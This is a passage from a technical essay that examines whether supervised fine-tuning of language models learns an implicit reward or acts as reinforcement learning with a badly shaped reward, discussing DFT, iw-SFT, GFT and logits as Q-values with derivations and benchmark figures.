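or at 0.9, if that is lower. With $\beta=1$ the model stops at 0.731, where the reward gap has reached its limit of 1. SFT goes on to 0.9. The two agree only once $\beta$ is no more than $1/\ln 9$, about 0.455, because the gap of $2.197\beta$ that SFT needs then fits within the bound.

The bound matters more when the base model starts further from the demonstrations.

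| $\beta$ | Total variation, base model gives A 50% | Total variation, base model gives A 1% | SFT, either base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 60.0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The penalty in Wang and colleagues' objective worked until the step where they let the reward grow without limit.

It is harder to say whether the bound would matter for a real model, because that depends on $\beta$, which SFT leaves undetermined, and on what counts as an action. If a whole response is one action, the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most $1/\beta$, which is 100 at the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues use for DPO. Suppose the base model gives a 200-token demonstration a probability of $e^{-200}$, or $e^{-1}$ per token on average. Under total variation, the demonstration's probability would then stop rising near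 $e^{-100}$, far below the level SFT aims for. If each token is an action and rewards add up without a discount, each token has its own bound, which would hardly be noticeable at $\beta=0.01$. Wang and colleagues begin with distributions over tokens and end with a reward for the whole response, so their derivation doesn't settle which case applies.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Wang and colleagues are right that the model is always optimal for its current implicit reward, but this is true for any training method.

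Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove it for rewards with an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$. Take any policy $\bar\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward makes $\bar\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

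With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but a policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, since those in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ free choices, one value for each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same family of rewards and selects one by least squares, a convention that does not come from the data.

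For a KL penalty, the log-ratio to the reference model replaces $\log\bar\pi$. Suppose we swap the labels in the two-answer data, so that 90% of the demonstrations are B. SFT now ends with A at 10%, the implicit reward is $-1.609\beta$ for A and $0.588\beta$ for B, and the model is optimal for that reward. A model trained to make the demonstrations less likely, or one with random weights, would also be optimal for its own implicit reward. So optimality alone doesn't show that SFT has learned what the expert wanted.

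Unlike these other procedures, SFT raises the average implicit reward of the demonstrations. But that average is the fall in the SFT loss, so raising it is the same as maximum likelihood training.

If there is no discount and the final value is zero, the rewards given by different choices of $v$ all rank whole responses to a prompt in the same order, because the intermediate values cancel. But these rewards can divide the total among the tokens very differently, so a claim about which token deserves credit needs more support than a claim about which answer is better.

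Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. A set of SFT demonstrations provides neither kind of evidence. It records responses in a single environment, where choosing a token always appends it to the text.

### What is constant in the SFT objective

The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper describes the KL term as becoming constant with respect to the policy during optimisation. The term that is actually constant in their final formula is

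$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

the average log-probability that the base model gives to the demonstrations. The penalty is a different quantity:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model averages over the trained model's own answers and includes its log-probabilities, so it changes whenever the trained model does. In the two-answer example with a 50/50 base model, the base model's log-probability for either answer stays at −0.693. As the trained model's probability of A rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the KL rises from 0 to 0.082, 0.368 and 0.637.

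In the derivation, the penalty is part of $V^*(s_0)$, which cancels when the implicit reward is substituted. This cancellation is valid when the reward is unbounded, and it reflects the same fact as the exact-matching constraint.

An objective that keeps the penalty behaves differently. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) write the general fine-tuning objective as the forward KL from the data to the model plus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the model to the reference model. For the two-answer example with $\beta=1$, its minimum is at 71.3%, because the penalty still has a gradient there. Wang and colleagues cite this objective as similar to their own.

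Wang and colleagues are right that the SFT loss has no term that keeps the model close to the base model, though this is clear from the loss itself. Their derivation doesn't establish the further claim that SFT should move the model less. A problem that requires an exact match has the same solution for every $\beta$, so it implies no preferred amount of drift.

### When learning a reward should make no difference

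Swamy and colleagues study the relation between rewards and likelihood at the preference stage. Training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning usually works better than methods such as DPO, which fit the policy directly to human preference comparisons. They find this puzzling, because a reward model trained on the comparisons can only lose information about them, and sampling from the policy creates no new human judgements.

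Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then finding its optimal policy provably gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. This requires exact optimisation, no reference model, and a one-to-one correspondence between the possible reward models and the possible policies. Both methods then search the same set of candidates, described either as rewards or as policies. A similar result holds with a reference model if the network can represent the best policies overall.

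They also prove that a linear version of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) has the same average update as SFT. SPIN treats each demonstration as the better answer and a sample from the model as the worse one, which looks like learning a reward by contrast. The linear version's additional term is the average gradient of the log-probability of the model's own samples, which is always zero because probabilities sum to one. The theorem does not cover versions with other loss functions.

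In preference learning, practice doesn't match the theory. The team trained Pythia models, which are open language models, to summarise text. Their reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as DPO, with one linear layer added, and was trained on the same comparisons. For "online DPO", they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

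In the revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, the 1.4-billion-parameter model won 26.2% of comparisons after SFT, 49.7% after DPO, and 52.2% after DPO with a second pass over the data. Online DPO won 56.1% starting from the SFT model and 59.3% starting from the DPO model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model won 54.9% after DPO and 60.8% after online DPO starting from the SFT model. The reward model used in online DPO was trained only on training comparisons that DPO also used, yet it raised win rates by about six to ten percentage points over a single pass of DPO.

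Weaker regularisation in DPO is one possible explanation, similar to Wang and colleagues' concern about SFT. Swamy and colleagues doubt that it is sufficient, because both arms of their experiment used the same regulariser. Another possible explanation is more training data for the policy, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate.

They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training finds a simple reward model more easily than a complicated policy, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This explanation is supported by the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

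If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing a good summary is about as easy as judging one. When the task was to write two-word summaries, which made the two about equally easy, online DPO improved on DPO by about one point at most. The advantage also vanished when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model for that score would have to contain the reference summaries, and a policy with access to them could copy them. These are good tests of the explanation, but they cover one kind of task and fairly small models.

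This matters for SFT because its implicit reward has a restricted form. A separate reward model can score a finished answer in any way, but an implicit reward has to be a sum over tokens of the policy's log-probabilities, each of which already takes into account everything that might follow. Swamy and colleagues point out that such a reward is a Q-function, which directly determines the policy, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy. In their tests on held-out comparisons, reward models restricted to this form were less accurate than unrestricted ones, and including a reference model, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. They trained these models on comparisons, but the rewards that SFT yields have the same form and so should also be less accurate than unrestricted ones.

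### What defenders of the reward view can reply

The equivalence between SFT and reward learning still holds as a duality. The shorter derivation, which fits the reward by maximum likelihood, doesn't use total variation, so restoring the bound doesn't affect it. Dual variables can also be useful. For example, planners use them to decide which constraint in an optimisation problem is worth relaxing.

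The value of the implicit reward then depends on what it predicts. Cao and colleagues explain the interest in rewards with the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past behaviour can fail when circumstances change, whereas knowing what people are trying to achieve lets one predict how they will adapt. For a language model, the comparable tests are whether the implicit reward can rank answers that the model did not write, and whether further training on it produces a better model. Li and colleagues report that further training did produce a better model, using rewards that compare a finished SFT model with a checkpoint from halfway through its training.

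Such a result would be compatible with maximum likelihood. A reward computed from two models' probabilities contains only information already in those models, but it may put that information in a form that another training method can use.

For SFT, the duality does not guarantee that the reward is accurate. Li and colleagues prove that the error in the reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy, where $\mu$ measures how strongly convex the regularizer on the reward function is. But their proof that SFT is a form of IQ-Learn removes that regularizer, so $\mu$ is zero and the bound no longer limits the error.

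Wulfmeier and colleagues restore the penalty on the reward's size, and their method does go beyond maximum likelihood. Evidence that their loss works better than SFT supports learning a reward with some limit on its size, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT, which omits the penalty, already learns such a reward.

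## The case that it is reinforcement learning with a badly shaped reward

Some researchers describe SFT in terms of reward but don't claim that the model learns one. They say the demonstrations fix the reward in advance, with an answer getting 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. They argue that SFT distorts this reward by dividing it by the model's own probability for the answer, and that the distortion should be fixed by changing each token's weight in the loss.

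### The policy-gradient identity

Reinforcement learning is on-policy when it trains the model on answers that the model has just sampled. To raise the expected reward $J$, it follows the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

which pushes up the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, class SFT as off-policy, because its responses come from elsewhere. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, nevertheless write its gradient in on-policy form. For a prompt with a single demonstration $y^*$,

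$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\rho(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\rho(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for all others, so only the demonstrated answer's term remains in the sum. Multiplying and dividing that term by $\pi_\theta$ turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers. The left side is the direction in which SFT moves the model, and the right side is a policy gradient with reward $\rho(y)$. The identity is exact whenever the model assigns the demonstration nonzero probability.

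If a prompt has several demonstrations, the numerator becomes the share of them that give answer $y$. In the two-answer example, where 90% of the demonstrations are A, a model at 50/50 gets a reward of $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for A and 0.2 for B. At 90/10 both rewards are 1, and training stops because a reward that is the same for every answer produces no gradient on average. At 99/1 the reward for B is 10, which raises B's probability back toward 10%. Dividing by the probability therefore makes SFT match the frequencies in the demonstrations.

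This reward changes whenever the model does, unlike the usual rewards in reinforcement learning. It also depends on the choice to average over the model's answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper from some months earlier, averages over the dataset instead and treats ordinary SFT as the case where every example has a reward of +1. The gradient is the same, and no inverse probability appears in it.

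### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t,\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the training software treat the multiplier as a constant. Since the gradient of $\log p$ is $1/p$ times the gradient of $p$, the multiplier cancels the $1/p$. DFT therefore maximises the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm, which requires changing only one line of code.

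Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the mathematics dataset NuminaMath-CoT, then tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
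| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On OlympiadBench, one of the harder tests, SFT lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. Better data helped SFT a lot. After three passes over reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the same model averaged 29.16% with SFT and 38.19% with DFT. On HumanEval, a code generation test, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

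DFT did worse than SFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by confidence reinforces the model's existing predictions, which doesn't help when it has to learn something new.

The identity applies to whole responses, but the DFT loss works on single tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted each response by its full probability, as the derivation suggests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15.75%, slightly below its score before training, because these probabilities are so small that almost no training signal remains. The token version trains the model to predict each token from the demonstration's preceding text, so it never trains on states that the model reached by itself. Its success supports reweighting tokens more than it supports the on-policy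 reading of SFT.

DFT also changes the solution that training converges to. In the two-answer example it maximises $0.9p+0.1(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1$, so a model trained for long enough would always answer A. This is harmless, even useful, when A is the correct solution to a mathematics problem, but it would be a poor result if the demonstrations recorded a variety of acceptable answers.

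### Whether the inverse probability makes SFT unstable

Wu and colleagues argue that the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ makes gradients excessively large when the model finds the demonstration unlikely, and that training becomes unstable as a result. But a network does not adjust probabilities directly. It produces a score for each possible token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, raising its logit slightly raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The size of the SFT gradient on that logit is therefore

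$$\frac1p\times p(1-p)=1-p$$

which never exceeds 1. For DFT it is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds ¼.

| Probability of the target token | SFT gradient, $1-p$ | DFT gradient, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gradients on the other logits also add up to $1-p$ in magnitude, so the total stays below 2 however unlikely the token is. Gradients on the weights can still grow large for reasons inside the network, but not because of the inverse probability.

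A reward equal to the inverse of a demonstration's probability would cause trouble for an algorithm that sampled from the model. If a demonstration has probability $e^{-200}$, the algorithm would need about $e^{200}$ samples to draw it once, and would then receive a reward of $e^{200}$. Importance weights are known for their high variance, but SFT never computes any. It reads the demonstration from the dataset every time, with a weight of 1.

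The argument survives only as a point about relative emphasis. SFT gives a token at $p=0.01$ about ten times the gradient of a token at $p=0.9$, whereas DFT gives it about a ninth as much. Whether DFT's weighting is an improvement depends on what the unlikely tokens are. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT leaves at the lowest probabilities are mostly connectives and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, where a demonstration's exact wording hardly matters.

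### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect SFT to reward by a different route, which does not need the inverse probability. Suppose a policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$ produced a pool of answers and someone kept only the successful ones. Let $R$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If $\pi_{\text{data}}$ can produce every answer that the model can, the model's expected reward is

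$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

because $u\ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$. On the right, only $R\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the model, and its average is the log-probability of the successful answers multiplied by the success rate. Maximising the bound is SFT on the filtered data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves the same bound for an exact-match reward.

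The two sides of the bound have the same value and the same gradient when $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{data}}$. If a model starts training on its own successful answers, its first SFT step is therefore a policy-gradient step. After that, the bound loosens as the model moves away from $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

Qin and Springenberg use a choice between two levers to illustrate the drawback. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right lever always gives 1, and the data come from pulling each equally often. Right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one among the successes, so SFT learns to pull right two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. That is better than the original 3/4 but worse than the 1 it would get by always pulling right. At the SFT solution, the bound is about 0.79. Pulling right more often would raise the true reward but lower the bound, which heavily penalizes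 giving a low probability to any answer in the filtered data.

Their importance-weighted version, iw-SFT, multiplies each example's loss by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$, where $q$ is a recent copy of the model. As $q$ approaches the current model, the weighted gradient approaches the true policy gradient. In the lever example, if training converges before each update of $q$, the probability of pulling right rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and approaches 1. For whole responses, DFT would be the special case that treats every answer as equally likely under $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

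For their main test, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same traces, iw-SFT raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and from 94.4% to 94.8% on MATH 500. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three more correct answers. On the first AIME paper of 2025, Qin and Springenberg report 53.3% for iw-SFT in their model card and 60.0% for SFT, which means iw-SFT solved one fewer problem.

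The language-model experiment also departs from the theory. The traces came from another company's closed model, so Qin and Springenberg could not compute $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and used the Qwen model as it was before fine-tuning. The weights then measure how much more likely an example has become since training began, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Their robot-control experiments follow the derivation more closely, since they could fit $\pi_{\text{data}}$ to the full dataset. On mixed-quality data for a simulated walker, SFT scored 58.8, rising to 66.2 when they sampled better trajectories more often and to 75.8 when they also added importance weights. On data from expert controllers, the three methods scored about the same.

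In Wu and colleagues' mathematics tests, DFT had a higher average than iw-SFT for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on which iw-SFT averaged 39.60% and DFT 37.15%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduces a competing method, reports less favourable results for both. On AIME 2024, the model scored 11.25% before training, 10.73% after DFT and 17.64% after iw-SFT. Both methods made it worse at following instructions, with its score on the IFEval test falling from 73.94% to 47.34% after DFT and 43.92% after iw-SFT.

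### Group Fine-Tuning

In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) start from the same identity and find two problems: each prompt rewards only one exact answer, and the inverse probability can make gradients explode. Their method, Group Fine-Tuning, collects eight responses to each prompt: the demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model being trained. It scores them all, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so the model is pushed towards responses that score above the mean and away from those below it. It also multiplies a token's loss by the token's probability, as DFT does, but only when that probability is below a threshold. A threshold near 0.7 worked best.

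Gan and colleagues' loss and printed gradient for this second part are inconsistent. Differentiating the loss gives DFT's gradient below the threshold and SFT's above it. The printed gradient has an extra factor of $1/p$, which would give SFT's gradient below the threshold and a larger one above it. Only the loss matches their description of the method.

On the MATH test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 46.54% to 60.66% with SFT, 64.35% with DFT and 70.50% with GFT. GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method, reached 65.97%. Adding only GFT's token weights to SFT gave 63.91%, and adding only its group scores gave 65.97%, so the group scores account for more of the gain. Because they include a scorer's judgement of new answers, which demonstrations do not contain, most of GFT's gain is weak evidence about the inverse probability.

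GFT did not always outperform SFT, which scored higher on MATH with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct (46.51% to 44.79%). LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, got worse on five of six tests after SFT and on five of six after DFT, but improved on all six after GFT. GFT also preserved more of this model's earlier ability than SFT did. Accuracy on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, fell from 86.36% to 78.73% after SFT and to 84.65% after GFT.

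These experiments also suggest that DFT's advantage depends on how researchers sample answers. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while Gan and colleagues used 0.5, which favours more likely tokens. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 examples from the same dataset.

| Test and temperature | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
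| AMC23, 1.0 | 19.38 | 18.75 | 38.13 |
| AMC23, 0.5 | 30.16 | 31.25 | 36.40 |
| Minerva Math, 1.0 | 8.51 | 13.04 | 20.94 |
| Minerva Math, 0.5 | 10.51 | 23.99 | 23.75 |

At the lower temperature, DFT's lead shrinks from 19 points to 5 on AMC23 and disappears on Minerva Math. Other details of the two set-ups may differ, but the lead should shrink if much of DFT's gain comes from sharpening the model's distribution, since a lower temperature does that without any training.

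### When reweighting helps and when it hurts

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, treat the two losses as members of one family,

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which becomes $-\log p$ as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and $1-p$ at $\alpha=1$. SFT and DFT correspond to these two values. The gradient on the target logit has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a larger $\alpha$ directs training towards tokens that the model already considers likely.

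They expected the best choice to depend on the base model's existing ability in the domain, which they measured by the average probability it assigns to the training tokens. For mathematics, the average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles in which text characters form the shapes of letters.

In mathematics, all four models tested scored higher with the probability loss than with log-likelihood. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.67% with log-likelihood and 36.51% with the probability loss. It reached 38.16% with a log-likelihood that skipped every token below a probability of 0.2, which suggests that the unlikely tokens caused the lower score. In medicine the two losses were close, with LLaMA-3.1-8B scoring 47.23% with log-likelihood and 45.89% with the probability loss. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20% of the letter puzzles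 after training with log-likelihood and none after training with the probability loss.

This reversal is the best evidence on the question because the same change to the loss helped in one domain and ruined training in another. If the inverse probability were simply a defect, removing it should not stop a model from learning. The reversal also appeared within a single domain, general instruction tuning, where log-likelihood did better with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the probability loss did better with a 14-billion-parameter one.

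Average token probability is a rough measure of prior knowledge, because a model can predict the text of a solution well without being able to produce one. Before training, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the mathematics solutions an average token probability of 0.76 but answered fewer than 1% of the test problems correctly.

A demonstrated token can also have low probability for different reasons. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which works with the same family, distinguishes a gap in the model's knowledge from a conflict with it. Suppose the token has probability 0.01. If the rest is spread over thousands of tokens, the model has no strong prediction and should learn from the demonstration. If 0.98 is on one other token, the demonstration contradicts a confident prediction, and forcing the change may damage existing knowledge. SFT gives both cases a gradient of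 0.99, and DFT gives both 0.0099.

Their method, Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning, therefore chooses $\alpha$ for each token from how concentrated the model's whole prediction is. The loss behaves like log-likelihood when the prediction is spread out and like the probability loss when the model is confident. They report that the method beats log-likelihood in nearly all the domains they tested, both strong and weak. It still relies on the model being right when it is confident, but some demonstrations are meant to correct confident errors.

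They also offer a formula that sets $\alpha$ from the target token's probability alone. With $\alpha$ held fixed during each step, the gradients are about 0.98, 0.44 and 0.09 at probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, nearly the same as in SFT.

One of Wang, Liu and colleagues' theorems is wrong as stated. They claim that for any $\alpha$ the expected loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals the true distribution. In the two-answer example with $\alpha=1$, predicting the true 90/10 split gives an expected loss of 0.18, while predicting A every time gives 0.10. At $\alpha=0.5$ the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 98.8%. Among these losses, only log-likelihood has its minimum at 90%, so the closer the loss is to DFT, the sharper the model becomes and the less faithfully it matches the demonstrations.

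### Reweighting tokens instead of lowering the learning rate

The two interpretations of SFT's reward lead to different advice. Wang, Cheng and colleagues, who see SFT as learning an implicit reward without an effective penalty, recommend a smaller learning rate. That shrinks every token's update by the same factor, so the tenfold emphasis on unlikely tokens remains. Wu and colleagues recommend changing that emphasis. A developer could do both, but one does not replace the other. When Wu and colleagues varied the learning rate for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 1e-5 to 2e-4, DFT beat SFT at every setting, and both did worse at 1e-5 than at 5e-5 or 1e-4.

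Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a loss by measuring the probability that the base model gives to the training examples. When that probability is high, as in mathematics, they favour the probability loss or skipping unlikely tokens. They keep log-likelihood when the model's predictions are nearly uninformative.

DFT's loss, like SFT's, contains no reference model, so reweighting does not add the penalty that Wang, Cheng and colleagues find missing. If the base model gave A a probability of only 1% in the two-answer example, DFT's first push towards A would be about 110 times weaker than SFT's, but with enough training A's probability would still reach 100%.

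## Whether the recovered reward carries useful information

An implicit reward is useful if it ranks answers the SFT model did not write, or helps train a better model, more effectively than the SFT model's own probabilities. Being able to calculate the reward from those probabilities does not show that it does either. Researchers have tested both, though seldom on rewards from SFT alone.

### Logits as Q-values

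With an entropy bonus, the best policy has the same softmax form as a language model, with Q-values in place of logits:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_b e^{l_b}},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\beta}}$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From r to Q* that a language model's logits are always the optimal Q-values for some reward. The result takes the same form with a KL penalty if each token's reward includes the reference model's log-probability. They also prove that, for text, rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one, and use this to derive DPO at the token level.

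If logits are Q-values, the value of a state is the log-sum-exp of its logits, $\log\sum_a e^{l_a}$ when $\beta=1$. Computing this takes one pass through the network, whereas estimating a value usually means sampling many continuations and averaging their rewards.

Wang and colleagues extend the claim to SFT. Their Theorem 2 gives the logit of token $a$ as

$$l_a = Q(s,a)+C(s)$$

where $C(s)$ depends on the state but not on the token. The proof sets the two softmax formulas equal and takes logarithms. All it needs from SFT is that the model is optimal for its own implicit reward, which is true of any model.

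The term $C(s)$ is a serious gap because the demonstrations don't determine it. In the two-answer example, logits of 2.197 and 0 give A 90%, and their log-sum-exp is 2.303. Adding 5 to both logits leaves A at 90% but raises the log-sum-exp to 7.303. The SFT loss is the same in both cases. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge this free parameter and warn that the resulting sequence of values may not be smooth.

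This is the same freedom that Cao and colleagues found in rewards, where one value can be chosen arbitrarily for each state. The choice does not change the ranking of finished answers, but it can change the value of a half-finished answer and the credit each token receives. The data alone do not make the reward unique, because two networks with identical probabilities can have different logits. *LC-ERD* argues that the logits fix the value up to a constant and so make the reward unique, but a network's logits fix the log-sum-exp only for that network.

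Wang and colleagues deal with the gap through Assumption 2, that for most pairs of states $C$ differs by less than the true value $V$ does. The log-sum-exp, which is $V+C$ when $\beta=1$, would then put those states in the same order as $V$. They present this as a hypothesis, and testing it requires a definition of $V$ that does not rely on the logits. One option is to pay the whole implicit reward at the end of the response. The value of a partial answer $y_{<t}$ is then

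$$V(s_t)=V(s_0)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

which contains no free constant except the one that all answers to a prompt share. Checking whether the log-sum-exp orders the steps of an answer in the same way would test the assumption for this choice of reward. Wang and colleagues tested something weaker, whether different models order states alike.

### Agreement between models

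They sampled one solution to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and split the solutions into steps. For each model, they computed the log-sum-exp after the last token of every step and ranked the steps by this value. They compared the models' rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of step pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

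Four of the models were copies of the Llama 3 8B base model, each fine-tuned on a different quarter of UltraChat-200K. The others were Llama-3-Instruct, which has the same base but different fine-tuning data, and Zephyr, which has a different base but similar data. The correlation was close to 1 among the four copies and positive for every other pair. Wang and colleagues interpret this as indirect support for treating logits as values and for Assumption 2.

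Shared initialisation could easily explain why the four copies agree, since they started from the same weights and trained on similar conversations. Adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the SFT loss unchanged, so the gradient never acts on that constant directly, and it changes only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Much of the log-sum-exp may therefore come from the base model. Wang and colleagues did not run the natural control, which is to rank the same steps with the base model before any SFT.

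Zephyr's weights have a different origin, so shared initialisation can't explain its agreement with the Llama models. But the log-sum-exp may depend on features that any language model picks up, such as how far into a solution a step comes or how predictable the next token is. Zephyr also agreed much more closely with Llama-3-Instruct than with the four copies, even though its training data included UltraChat. If the values reflected a reward learned from the demonstrations, one would expect the opposite. Zephyr and Llama-3-Instruct had both gone through preference training, which may explain their closer agreement.

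More fundamentally, the models could agree because they share $C$ rather than $V$, and comparing their sums wouldn't show which one they share. Since MATH-500 has known answers, a stronger test would be to sample many continuations from each step and check whether steps with a higher log-sum-exp lead to correct answers more often.

### The implicit reward during training

Wang and colleagues also computed the DPO loss at several points during SFT, without training on it, using pairs of AlpacaEval 2 answers with existing preference labels. A lower loss means the implicit reward agrees better with those preferences. Checkpoints with a lower loss tended to score higher on AlpacaEval 2.

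The free constant does not affect this test, because the DPO loss compares complete answers to the same prompt. The result shows that SFT on UltraChat moves probability toward answers the judge prefers. But maximum likelihood predicts the same correlation, because a model that learns to imitate good answers should both write better answers and assign good answers higher probability. To distinguish the two views, one could test whether the log-ratio agrees with the labels better than the SFT model's plain log-probability does.

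Wang and colleagues also measured $V(s_0)$, the log-sum-exp at the first token of the response. It rose quickly and settled by about 150 steps, or roughly 19,000 conversations. When they ran DPO from checkpoints along the way, the results followed a very similar curve. They conclude that SFT brings the reward into a reasonable range in about the first 150 steps and that later steps refine it.

The early plateau in DPO results suggests that fine-tuning on a small part of the dataset provides most of the benefit to DPO. But $V(s_0)$, which contains the free constant, cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The model may also have learned the format of a chat reply by step 150, which would help DPO too.

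### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues put the reward to work. Having shown that the SFT loss is a case of the IQ-Learn objective, they use the finished SFT model to score the tokens of new answers and train on those scores. The reward for a token is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is the checkpoint from halfway through SFT. Starting from the SFT model, their method samples an answer to each prompt, adds up the rewards from each token to the end, and raises or lowers that token's log-probability in proportion to the sum. REINFORCE is the name of this basic policy-gradient method, and "dense" refers to rewarding every token.

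The reward subtracts the checkpoint's log-probability from the SFT model's because log-probabilities are never positive. If the reward were the SFT model's log-probability alone, each extra token would usually lower the total reward, and the model would learn to stop early.

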